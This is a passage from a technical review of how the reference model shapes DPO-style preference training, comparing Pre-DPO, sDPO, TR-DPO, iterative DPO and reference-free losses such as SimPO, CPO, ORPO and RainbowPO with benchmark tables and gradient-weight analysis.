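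They conclude more broadly that the choice of a single reference matters little and that the reference mainly keeps the model's text coherent. A reference's own accuracy correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the model trained with it, at 0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback, where the standard error was 0.31.

However, the experiment's settings made this outcome likely. It used a beta of 0.1 on log-probabilities averaged over tokens, which are hundreds of times smaller than the totals in standard DPO. If a reference's margin exceeds the initial model's by 0.5 per token, or about 150 over a 300-token response, the initial weight changes only from 0.500 to 0.512. With standard DPO and the same beta, the weight would be almost 1. Most references could therefore have little effect. The experiment is decent evidence against elaborate weighting rules, but it doesn't rule out the 4-point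 gain that Mistral Instruct gave at a beta of 1 with total log-probabilities.

### What compatibility could mean

In these studies, a reference counts as compatible if training with it worked, which is no help to someone choosing one in advance. The loss suggests a definition that developers could measure. If Δ_0 is the initial model's margin for a pair, the reference affects the start of training only through the difference

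$$d=\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\Delta_0$$

and the pair's initial weight is σ(βd). Family, size and tokenizer matter only through these differences. A reference is compatible, in this sense, if its differences give more weight to pairs from which the model benefits.

Liu and colleagues propose the KL divergence between the models as a possible measure of similarity, but note that estimates of it have high variance. Even an exact value would be only a rough guide. If one reference assigns every plausible response a much lower probability than another does, its KL divergence from the initial model can be large, even though both may give the same margins and therefore the same DPO loss.

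The spread of d shows how much influence the reference has at a given beta. When d has a standard deviation of 40, a pair one standard deviation above zero starts with a weight of 0.60 at a beta of 0.01 and 0.98 at a beta of 0.1. A fair comparison of references would therefore tune beta for each one or rescale the differences to the same spread.

The reference's influence is useful when it directs training toward pairs with more reliable labels. To test this, developers can blindly relabel some pairs with very high d and some with very low d, as they would for misranked pairs, and check whether the new labels agree with the old ones more often in the high group. Very large values of d on ordinary pairs may come from a wrong template or a missing end marker, which developers can check for before training.

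The most informative experiment would be to shuffle the values of d among the pairs and train again. This keeps the spread of the initial weights but breaks the link between each value and the responses it was computed from. If the shuffled run did as well as the real one, the benefit would come from the uneven weights or the change in effective beta, not from the reference being stronger. If it did clearly worse, the benefit would come from the reference's information about particular responses, and developers could then test whether models from the same family provide more of it.

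## Reference models that have already been preference-trained

A developer without a suitable outside model can make a stronger reference by preference-training the model at hand. The improved copy has the same tokenizer and chat template as the initial model, which prevents most formatting mistakes. Liu and colleagues did this once in the appendix experiment with their best Mistral model and gained half a point. Three methods build on the idea. Pre-DPO trains the initial model again with the improved copy as the reference. sDPO continues training the improved copy and also uses it as the new reference. TR-DPO updates the reference repeatedly within a single run.

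All three change the ideal target in the same way. If a first round with a beta of β₁ reaches the RLHF optimum, its result is proportional to the original reference times exp(r/β₁). A second round that uses this result as its reference multiplies it by another such factor:

$$\pi_2^{*}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_1}\,e^{r/\beta_2}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}},\qquad \frac{1}{\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}}=\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

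Two rounds at a beta of 0.1 therefore have the same target as one round at 0.05. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, a preference-trained reference would have no advantage over a lower beta. Any advantage in practice must come from how training proceeds with limited steps and data.

### Training twice from the same starting point

In Pre-DPO, Pan and colleagues first train the initial model with DPO or SimPO. They then return to the initial weights and run DPO on the same preference pairs, using the trained model as the reference.

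Take two pairs that both have a margin of −5 under the initial model. The first round raises one margin to +15 and lowers the other to −25. With a beta of 0.1, the second round starts with these weights:

$$\sigma\big(0.1\,(15-(-5))\big)=0.88,\qquad \sigma\big(0.1\,(-25-(-5))\big)=0.12$$

Ordinary DPO would start both pairs at a weight of 0.50. Pre-DPO gives a high weight to the pair that the first round learned and a weight near zero to the pair that it moved the wrong way. If both rounds use DPO with the same beta, a pair that ends the first round with weight w starts the second with weight 1 − w.

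Pan and colleagues argue that the favored pairs are easier to learn and suit the model better. But focal loss, one of the methods they cite in support of uneven weights, gives hard examples more weight. Whether hard examples should get more or less weight probably depends on why they are hard. A mislabeled pair conflicts with many correct ones, so the first round may fail to learn it, and ignoring it in the second round would help. But a correct pair about something rare could get the same low weight, and the model would not learn from it.

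The Pre-DPO paper tests the method on two sizes of model, each in a base version with supervised training on UltraChat and an official Instruct version. Each cell in the table gives the score after the first round, then after Pre-DPO.

| Model | First round | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | DPO | 10.5 → 12.5 | 10.6 → 11.9 |
| | SimPO | 13.1 → 18.1 | 11.7 → 14.0 |
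| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | DPO | 36.3 → 39.3 | 30.6 → 34.7 |
| | SimPO | 33.8 → 35.0 | 28.1 → 30.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | DPO | 24.8 → 27.4 | 33.1 → 32.6 |
| | SimPO | 34.7 → 37.2 | 38.1 → 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | DPO | 52.2 → 53.3 | 62.9 → 68.8 |
| | SimPO | 51.7 → 54.6 | 62.4 → 64.5 |

The length-controlled win rate rose in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. The Arena-Hard score rose in seven, and the average gain was 2.6 points. Many of the individual gains are within the noise of a single evaluation, but a higher win rate in all eight comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance. Longer answers don't explain the improvement either, since the average response grew by less than 4 percent in seven comparisons and became shorter in the other, Qwen's supervised model with a SimPO guide.

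As with the stronger references in the previous section, the best beta was usually higher. For both supervised models, ordinary DPO worked best at 0.005, while Pre-DPO with a DPO guide worked best at 0.05 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. A round at 0.005 followed by one at 0.05 has an effective beta of 0.0045. With a second round at 0.2, it is 0.0049. The ideal target is almost the same as the first round's, so a lower effective beta can't explain the gains on these models. The uneven weights are a more likely cause.

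### The controls for extra training

Pre-DPO takes about twice as much computation as one DPO run, but running DPO for two epochs did not match its results. With the supervised Llama model, two epochs of DPO gave a length-controlled win rate of 11.0, compared with 12.5 for Pre-DPO. With the Instruct version, the win rates were 35.2 and 39.3, and DPO scored a point lower after two epochs than after one.

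A second control is missing, in which training continues from the guide with the guide also as the reference, using the same amount of computation as Pre-DPO. All weights would then restart at 0.50. If this did as well as Pre-DPO, the gain would come from renewing the reference rather than from the unequal weights.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the guiding reference model should already have been trained on the preference pairs. They split UltraFeedback into halves A and B and trained a supervised fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on each half, using three different references.

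| Training data | Initial model as reference | Guide trained on the same half | Guide trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

They conclude that a guiding reference model works better on pairs it was trained on. The differences of 1.0 and 0.3 points are too small to establish this, and on half B Pre-DPO barely improved on DPO.

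Their last piece of evidence is that, after training, the mean and median weights on the training pairs were higher for Pre-DPO than for DPO, which they take as a sign of better data use. But a reference with higher margins raises the weights even if the trained model is the same, so the weights alone are weak evidence of how much the model learned. For example, if the trained policy has a margin of +20 on a pair, then at the beta of 0.01 used for this measurement, the pair's weight is 0.44 when the reference is an initial model with a margin of −5, and 0.49 when it is a guide with a margin of +15.

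### Training in stages

A developer can also update the reference in stages. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the preference data into chunks and runs DPO on one chunk at a time. Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference.

The first comparison was between reference models for two models built on Mistral 7B and trained on UltraFeedback. The scores are averages over four multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (everyday situations), MMLU and TruthfulQA.

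| Reference | Mistral 7B OpenOrca | OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 65.84 | 66.10 |
| The model itself | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel's 7B model, already trained with DPO | 70.13 | 69.72 |

The small DPO-trained reference beat one ten times its size, and Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier preference training matters more than general ability. But the comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of a shared base model, because Intel's model, like the one being trained, builds on Mistral 7B, while SOLAR-0-70B builds on Llama 2.

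The main experiment trained a supervised fine-tuned SOLAR 10.7B, first on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. OpenOrca came first because the initial model already ranked more of its pairs correctly. The table includes EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding.

| Training of SOLAR 10.7B | Four-test average | TruthfulQA | EQ-Bench | MT-Bench |
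|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.51 | 58.80 | 60.48 | 7.14 |
| DPO on all pairs at once | 72.67 | 67.90 | 61.02 | 7.35 |
| sDPO, easier dataset first | 74.31 | 72.45 | 68.83 | 7.43 |
| sDPO, random split | 72.56 | 67.81 | | |

sDPO gained 1.64 points over ordinary DPO on the four-test average, and TruthfulQA accounts for about 70 percent of that. The bottom row undercuts the paper's explanation. With a random split, the second stage also gets a preference-trained reference, yet the result was no better than DPO on everything at once. So the order of the datasets seems to matter more than the renewed reference. A run in the same order, with the original supervised model as the reference throughout, would test this directly.

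DPO's loss pushes the policy margin above the reference margin, but nothing prevents it from staying below on some pairs. The reference margin is therefore not a lower bound, although Kim and colleagues explain the method by calling it one that each stage raises. On UltraFeedback, they measured an average margin of −38.60 under the supervised model, −25.10 after the OpenOrca stage and 84.35 after the UltraFeedback stage. The first rise, of 13.5, came from training on OpenOrca pairs, so some of what the model learned from them carried over to UltraFeedback.

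Kim and colleagues interpret the jump to 84.35 as overfitting and warn against downloading a preference-trained model as a reference, since its developers may have trained it on the same pairs. This seems to conflict with Pre-DPO, whose reference model, the guide, is trained on every pair by design. Kim and colleagues didn't run DPO with the overfitted reference, but we can estimate its effect from the margins. The reference margin of 84.35 is 123 higher than the supervised model's −38.60. At a beta of 0.1, a pair with this difference starts with a weight of 0.999995, so if most pairs are like this, they all start with nearly the same weight. At a beta of 0.01, the weight is 0.77, which leaves room for differences between pairs. Training the guide only briefly, or using a low beta in the second round, avoids the problem.

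They also considered starting the second stage from the original supervised model with the improved model as the reference, which is nearly Pre-DPO. They rejected it because the loss started much higher. A high initial loss should be expected when the reference has higher margins than the initial model, and it isn't a sign of failure. The paper reports no benchmark scores for this version.

### Moving the reference during training

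Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference while DPO is running. They call the method Trust Region DPO, or TR-DPO, after optimization methods that confine each step to a neighborhood of the current point. It has two versions. The soft update averages the weights of the two models after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

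The hard update copies the trained model into the reference every τ steps:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\theta$$

No gradient passes through either update. The reference has to stay in memory because its log-probabilities cannot be computed in advance, but training took only about 4 percent longer with soft updates and 3 percent longer with hard ones.

Their motivation is overoptimization, in which a model's quality declines as it moves farther from the reference. They trace it to the curvature of the loss. With s as beta times the relative margin, with its sign reversed, the second derivative for one pair is

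$$\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sigma(s)\,\nabla^2_\theta s+\sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta s\,(\nabla_\theta s)^{\top}$$

As the relative margin grows, σ(s) goes to zero and both terms vanish. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a model can then get stuck on a flat part of the loss if its chosen responses have begun to lose probability. Replacing the reference with a copy of the current model returns σ(s) to one half and makes the loss steep again.

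This explains why training speeds up after an update, but not why the lost probability should return to the chosen responses. The gradient still points toward a wider margin, and the margin can widen while both responses become less probable. The hoped-for effect did appear in a tiny recurrent network trained on a single preference pair. Over 100 runs, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, whereas both versions of TR-DPO moved it to the chosen sequence.

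GPT-4 judged TR-DPO against DPO on dialogue and summarization in three sizes of Pythia, with 500 answers per comparison. TR-DPO with hard updates every 512 steps won more often than it lost in five of the six comparisons, but with soft updates (α = 0.6) it did so in only three.

There is reason for caution about the hard-update results on summarization. With 73,396 pairs, a batch size of 128 and one epoch, training lasts about 573 steps. The reference therefore changed only once, with 61 steps left and the learning rate down to about 13 percent of its peak, if it decayed to zero. Until then the run was ordinary DPO. Yet the judge preferred summaries from the 6.9B model trained with hard updates to DPO's by 49.4 to 41.0 percent. A change that late is unlikely to have had so large an effect, unless the paper counts steps differently, and the difference is only about two standard errors.

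The results with Llama 3 8B are stronger. There the reference changed every 32 steps, or about 14 times in the run.

| Method | Supervised model, length-controlled | Supervised model, Arena-Hard | Instruct, length-controlled | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.5 | 3.2 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft (α = 0.8) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
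| TR-DPO, hard (τ = 32) | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The comparison favors TR-DPO in two ways. The DPO scores come from the SimPO paper, so the two methods didn't share a training run or a search for settings. TR-DPO's settings, α = 0.8 and τ = 32, were also the best of those tried on AlpacaEval 2 itself. TR-DPO is sensitive to these settings. On the supervised model, soft updates with α = 0.1 or 0.2 did slightly worse than DPO, and training became unstable at α = 0.9 or with τ below 16.

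The soft-update scores are also hard to reconcile with the stated rule. Averaging at every step with α = 0.1 produces a reference that trails the model by 9 steps on average, about the same as copying the model every 16 steps. But the soft version scored 17.2 and the hard version 26.4. Perhaps the software averaged less often than the paper states. The TRL library's implementation, for example, averages only once every set number of steps.

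Pan and colleagues object that frequent updates weaken the reference's restraint on the model and make the weights of different pairs more alike, whereas Pre-DPO is designed to make the weights differ more. Right after a hard update, every pair has a weight of 0.50, including those the model has already learned thoroughly. If both methods work, a preference-trained reference can't help only by making the weights unequal.

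### The 2026 rerun

Yuan and colleagues reran TR-DPO as a baseline for HyPO, their method of clipping the reference margin. The table gives DPO's score, then TR-DPO's.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 22.6 → 24.9 | 7.9 → 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 → 36.5 | 15.4 → 18.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 24.3 → 31.8 | 23.0 → 31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 → 46.7 | 31.5 → 32.5 |

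This is the best evidence for TR-DPO, because it comes from a group with no stake in the method and uses a stronger DPO baseline. For the supervised Llama model, DPO scored 6 points higher than in the original comparison, and TR-DPO still beat it by 7.5 points. The gains on Mistral were much smaller, at 2.3 and 1.4 points.

Yuan and colleagues did little tuning, trying only two learning rates and two betas (0.01 and 0.1) and choosing by the lowest validation loss. Validation loss is a poor guide here because each hard update resets it to 0.69, however good the model has become. Better tuning could change the gap in either direction.

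### What a moving reference no longer limits

In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model near one that people have already examined. If the reference moves, the penalty limits only the distance from the latest reference. The toy example with three responses shows the difference. It starts from the second reference, which gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to the responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Beta stays at 1, and each round reaches its optimum, which becomes the next reference.

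| After round | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 3.67 |

Each round changes the model only slightly, but after four rounds it has little in common with the original. The effective beta after T rounds is β/T, so with enough rounds the penalty disappears. This helps if the reward is right, as it is here. If the reward also favors something undesirable, such as needless length, repeated rounds strengthen that preference just as much.

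Gorbatovski and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether drift does harm in practice. They trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue at several betas, measured the KL divergence from the supervised model, and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same close to the supervised model. DPO's ratings began to fall at larger divergences, while TR-DPO's continued to rise and reached a higher peak.

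DPO at a beta of 0.01 and TR-DPO at 0.03 ended at about the same distance from the supervised model. The formula predicts this for hard updates, since copying the policy into the reference twice in about 1,250 steps divides the run into three phases, and three rounds at 0.03 have an effective beta of 0.01. The match is partly luck, because no phase would have reached its optimum. But TR-DPO got better ratings and gave higher probabilities to both the chosen and the rejected responses, so less probability had gone to text outside the data. This suggests that lowering beta is not a full substitute for moving the reference, even when both end at a similar distance from the supervised model.

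A moving reference didn't entirely prevent collapse. At a beta of 0.01, the soft version of TR-DPO began to repeat words. Lower betas also made responses less varied for every method, although TR-DPO's responses had better ratings than DPO's at the same level of variety.

There are weak signs that the updates hurt performance in mathematics. On MixEval, a collection of questions from many benchmarks, the supervised Llama model scored 78.0 on GSM8K questions after DPO, 74.2 after soft updates and 72.0 after hard updates. On MATH questions the scores were 54.8, 52.3 and 51.3. The overall averages were almost identical, at 71.2, 71.1 and 71.3. Differences on single parts of MixEval may mean nothing, because some parts have very few questions. On one of them, every score is a multiple of 25 percent. For the Instruct model, hard updates raised the GSM8K score from 80.0 to 82.5 but lowered the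 MATH score from 65.2 to 51.6.

### Fixed and updated references in iterative DPO

The same choice comes up in iterative DPO, where the model writes new responses before each round and a judge or an answer checker turns them into preference pairs. Researchers often update the reference between rounds too. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024), for example, uses the previous round's model as the reference instead of the original base model.

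*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compares updating the reference every round with keeping it fixed, for models that solve mathematics problems over several turns. Updating it worked better by a large margin. With the original reference kept fixed and a KL coefficient of 0.1, a 7B Gemma model reached 79.9 percent on GSM8K and 48.0 percent on MATH. The paper's explanation is similar to what the formula implies, that updating the reference in effect optimizes the reward without a KL penalty. This is fairly safe in mathematics because a program can check the final answer, so the model can't raise its reward by sounding more convincing.

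The drawback was that the model's solutions quickly became more alike, which leaves fewer informative pairs for later rounds. To counter this, the researchers combined 20 attempts per problem from the current model with 10 from the previous one.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), doubling the number of pairs in the first round didn't match the gains from later rounds, so the benefit came from updating the model and not only from having more data. But later rounds change both the starting point and the responses, so the result can't show what a new reference contributes.

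Updating the reference is riskier when the judge makes mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy preferences have distorted one round's model, using it as the next reference passes the distortion on and may amplify it. In the formula, each round adds its reward, including any errors, to the exponent. This suggests that errors that differ from round to round partly cancel while the true preference accumulates, so the signal can improve relative to the noise. But an error that the judge repeats in every round, such as a bias toward long answers, accumulates as fast as the true preference.

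Another argument for updating the reference concerns the gradient. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which uses increasingly difficult pairs to train models that read images, makes an argument similar to Cha and Cho's about vanishing gradients, but for a fixed reference that gives almost no probability to the chosen responses in late stages. Updating the reference at each stage keeps the relative margin moderate. As with distilled models, a lower beta would also help, so this argument supports updating only if lowering beta has other drawbacks.

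Evidence on gradual drift in behavior is still limited. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studied whether repeated training strengthens a personality trait in Qwen3 4B. In one setup, every cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference. Neither of the traits shown for this setup, misanthropy and a belief in being lucky, grew over the cycles. This result is reassuring about resetting, but each cycle also reset the starting weights, so we can't attribute it to the fixed reference alone.

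A developer can combine a moving reference with a limit on total drift. As the previous section showed, DPO with several references and fixed weights is ordinary DPO with the weighted average of their margins. If each round weights the latest model's margin at 75 percent and the original's at 25 percent, the effective beta falls from round to round but never below a quarter of the beta in use. None of these experiments tested such a mixture. Without one, developers can still keep the original model and estimate the KL divergence from it using responses sampled after each round. The training loss no longer reflects this divergence once the reference has moved.

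## Removing the reference, or scoring with the wrong one

Since a moving reference already loosens the restraint on the model, it is natural to ask whether DPO needs a reference at all. Deleting it from the loss leaves

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\big]$$

Removing the reference from the DPO loss sets the reference margin to zero for every pair. This is equivalent to using a uniform reference, which gives every possible response the same probability. The gradient weight becomes σ(−βΔ_θ), which depends only on the policy margin Δ_θ. The weight still shrinks as the model learns a pair, unlike in the unweighted method that made Rafailov and colleagues' model degenerate.

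The RLHF objective behind the loss changes too. Suppose there are N possible responses, a number that any limit on length makes finite. Each has a reference log-probability of −log N, and the KL penalty turns into

$$-\,\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)-\beta\log N$$

H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. The last term is a constant, so without a reference the objective is the reward plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalence by repeating the DPO derivation with the entropy bonus in place of the penalty.

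Without a reference, the optimum is proportional to exp(r/β) alone. In the example with three responses and a beta of 1, it gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which is a better result than with either of the two references. But suppose there are also 1,000 strings of gibberish, each with a reward of −3. Together they would get 82 percent of the probability. If the first reference were used and gave them a total of 0.1 percent, the optimum would give them about 0.002 percent.

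Real vocabularies make this much worse. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^1351 strings of 300 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. A model trained without a reference writes fluently because training starts from fluent weights and stops long before the optimum.

### What happens when only the reference goes

Most methods without a reference add something else in its place, but Liu and colleagues changed the DPO loss only by removing the reference. They started from the same supervised Mistral 7B as in their other experiments. They also tried using the supervised model's probability of the response without the prompt as the reference. By Bayes' rule, dividing by this probability rewards responses from which a reader could guess the prompt. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 score at the best beta for each loss.

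| Reference | Score | Average length | Ranking accuracy by probability | Best beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.57 | 205 | 43.5% | |
| Supervised model (standard DPO) | 16.25 | 359 | 60.5% | 0.01 |
| Supervised model without the prompt | 13.63 | 389 | 60.2% | 0.01 |
| None | 12.84 | 745 | 69.7% | 100 |

All three losses improved the model, and standard DPO did best. Its lead of 3.4 points over the loss without a reference is only about two standard errors, and its lead over the prompt-free reference could be noise. Without a reference, the answers became twice as long as DPO's, a difference much too large to be noise.

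The gradient weights suggest a reason. A chosen response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one might start with a policy margin of −30 because of length alone, and one that is 50 tokens shorter with +30. At a beta of 0.1, the loss without a reference gives these pairs initial weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so the model learns mostly from pairs in which the longer response was chosen. DPO subtracts the reference margin, which contains the same length effect, so both pairs start at 0.50.

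The prompt-free reference supports this explanation. Its probabilities don't reflect whether a response answers the question, but they are low for long texts, and the average length stayed close to DPO's.

The best beta of 100 is surprisingly large compared with 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra entropy helps prevent degeneration, but the weights may offer a simpler explanation. At a beta of 100, a pair with a policy margin of −0.1 has a weight of almost 1, and a pair with a margin of +0.1 has a weight of almost 0. Training therefore pushes each misranked pair only until its order flips, which limits how far the model moves. This would also explain why the run had the highest ranking accuracy, even though its answers were worse than DPO's.

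The end-of-text token shows the same lack of control. Averaged over several values of beta, the loss without a reference gave this token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, but it separated chosen from rejected responses less. The model became less likely to stop in general and learned little about where a good answer ends.

### Length normalization and a target margin in SimPO

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference and corrects for length directly. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by beta, and a constant γ sets how far apart the two rewards should be. If a_w and a_l are these averages for the chosen and the rejected response, the loss is

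$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)\big]$$

The target margin γ works like a reference that scores every chosen response above the rejected one by the same amount. Pan and colleagues' best runs used a beta of 2.5 and a γ between 1.0 and 1.4. With those settings, a pair's weight stays above one half until the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.40 to 0.56 higher than the rejected one's. At that point, a typical token in the chosen response is 1.5 to 1.75 times as probable as one in the rejected response.

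SimPO applies its beta of 2.5 to the average log-probability per token. For a 300-token response, this is equivalent to a beta of about 0.008 on the total log-probability, within the 0.005 to 0.05 range that worked best for DPO in the same experiments. Comparing SimPO with DPO at the old default beta of 0.1 would therefore also compare two very different effective betas.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes SimPO's advantage as a reward that ranks responses in the same order as their likelihood during generation, which DPO's reward often doesn't do. This holds when likelihood means the average log-probability per token. A long chosen response can have a higher average than a short rejected one but a lower total probability, which is the chance that the model produces that exact text.

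SimPO also saves memory because training needs only one model. But according to a footnote in the paper, DPO could be just as efficient if the software computed the reference's probabilities separately, as TRL can.

### The likelihood term in CPO and ORPO

CPO, the contrastive method that worked from a base model in Saeidi and colleagues' experiments, keeps the loss with a uniform reference and adds a likelihood term for the chosen response. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) developed it for machine translation and justified dropping the reference with an argument about an ideal one. Suppose the reference matched the preferred data perfectly, so that it gave the chosen translation a probability of 1 and the rejected one some probability q. The reference margin would be −log q, and the DPO loss for the pair would be

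$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta(\Delta_\theta+\log q)}\big)=\log\!\big(q^{\beta}+e^{-\beta\Delta_\theta}\big)-\beta\log q$$

The last term doesn't depend on the trained model. Since q is at most 1, the term before it is at most log(1 + e^(−βΔ_θ)), which is the loss without a reference. *InPars+* (2025), a paper on generating synthetic data for search systems, summarizes CPO as minimizing an upper bound on the DPO loss with a uniform prior in place of the reference.

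The bound is valid but can be very loose. If q is e^(−100), beta is 0.1 and the policy margin has reached 50, the pair's weight is 0.993 with the ideal reference but 0.007 with the uniform one, so the two losses would train the model quite differently. A probability of 1 for the chosen response also implies that each sentence has only one acceptable translation. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect CPO to behave like DPO with an excellent reference, and the likelihood term probably does more to keep the model stable.

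*ORPO* (2024) combines supervised and preference training in one stage. There is no finished supervised model at that point to use as a reference. *RainbowPO* (2024), a framework that combines several DPO variants, writes the loss in terms of p, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

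The first term is supervised training on the chosen response. The second compares odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. According to the ORPO paper, a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected responses too strongly in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task. For example, if the chosen response has a p of 0.5, a log ratio of 2 requires the rejected response's p to fall to 0.07 when the loss compares probabilities, but only to 0.12 when it compares odds.

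ORPO's reported advantage over DPO depended on beta. Liu and colleagues point out that ORPO beat Zephyr, whose DPO stage used a beta of 0.1. Zephyr scored 13.42 in their table. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, and DPO with a beta of 0.01 scored 16.25.

### Keeping part of the reference

RainbowPO itself doesn't force a choice between a reference and none. It mixes the usual reference with an idealized policy that prefers every chosen response by a constant margin c. With a geometric mixture, like the one in the exact solution for several references, the reference margin becomes

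$$\alpha\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\alpha)\,c$$

An α of 1 gives DPO's reference margin, and an α of 0 gives a constant target margin as in SimPO. No language model could be the idealized policy, because it would have to know in advance which response the annotator would pick. This isn't a problem in practice, because the loss uses only the number c. With an α of 0.25, a reference margin of −40 counts as only −10 before the constant is added, which corrects misranked pairs less drastically than clipping their margins to zero.

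### Recent comparisons of the objectives

In 2026, Yuan and colleagues reran these methods as baselines to compare with clipping the reference margin. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the Arena-Hard score.

| Model | DPO | CPO | SimPO | RainbowPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 22.6 / 7.9 | 13.1 / 6.4 | 27.3 / 11.2 | 28.4 / 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 / 15.4 | 34.9 / 21.0 | 38.4 / 20.5 | 35.7 / 18.2 |
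| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 24.3 / 23.0 | 22.3 / 12.2 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 30.3 / 28.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 / 31.5 | 38.1 / 30.0 | 46.0 / 32.1 | 46.7 / 31.3 |

SimPO beat DPO on both benchmarks for all four models, by an average of 4.9 points on the first and 4.0 on the second. It also won five of the six comparisons in three further settings: a different dataset, a 12B Mistral model and Qwen 2.5 7B. DPO won only on Arena-Hard with the 12B model, 35.5 to 33.9.

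Liu and colleagues found that DPO does better with its reference than without. SimPO's better results without a reference don't necessarily contradict this, because SimPO also normalizes for length and adds a target margin. RainbowPO has similar additions and keeps part of the reference, and its average win rate was 35.3, compared with 35.6 for SimPO and 30.7 for DPO. This suggests that most of SimPO's gain comes from its additions rather than from removing the reference. The missing experiment is to train with SimPO's loss plus the full reference margin, also averaged per token, and with beta tuned again.

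CPO did worse than DPO on the length-controlled measure for every model, and much worse on the supervised Mistral. Its raw win rates were higher than its length-controlled ones for three of the four models, while DPO's were lower for three of the four. Longer answers from CPO would produce this pattern, and its preference term doesn't correct for length. Tuning may also have hurt CPO. The two betas that Yuan and colleagues tried for methods without length normalization were far from the 100 that worked best for Liu and colleagues' loss, although that loss had no likelihood term.

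TR-DPO keeps a reference but updates it during training. In the same rerun, it did about as well as SimPO, which removes the reference and corrects for length. TR-DPO's win rate was about 1 point higher than SimPO's on both Llama models and about 2 points lower on both Mistral models.

Whether DPO or SimPO scores higher also depends on the setting. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO led by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the two supervised models, but DPO led by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two Instruct models. They suspect that the training data explains the reversal. The supervised models trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, in which the two responses differ in length by an average of 46.5 percent of the longer one. The Instruct models trained on pairs they had generated themselves, with average differences of 29.6 and 22.4 percent, so length normalization had less to correct.

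This explanation is plausible, but the supervised and Instruct runs differ in model and data. Training an Instruct model on the original pairs would separate the effects of the two. Yuan and colleagues describe doing this, and SimPO was ahead on both of their Instruct models. If their pairs did contain the original responses, the data matter more than the starting model.

Chat-quality benchmarks may also miss a drawback of removing the reference. Pan and colleagues warn that SimPO is less robust and more prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had before training. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO models scored low on GSM8K, which is consistent with this warning.

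### Reference mismatch in image generation

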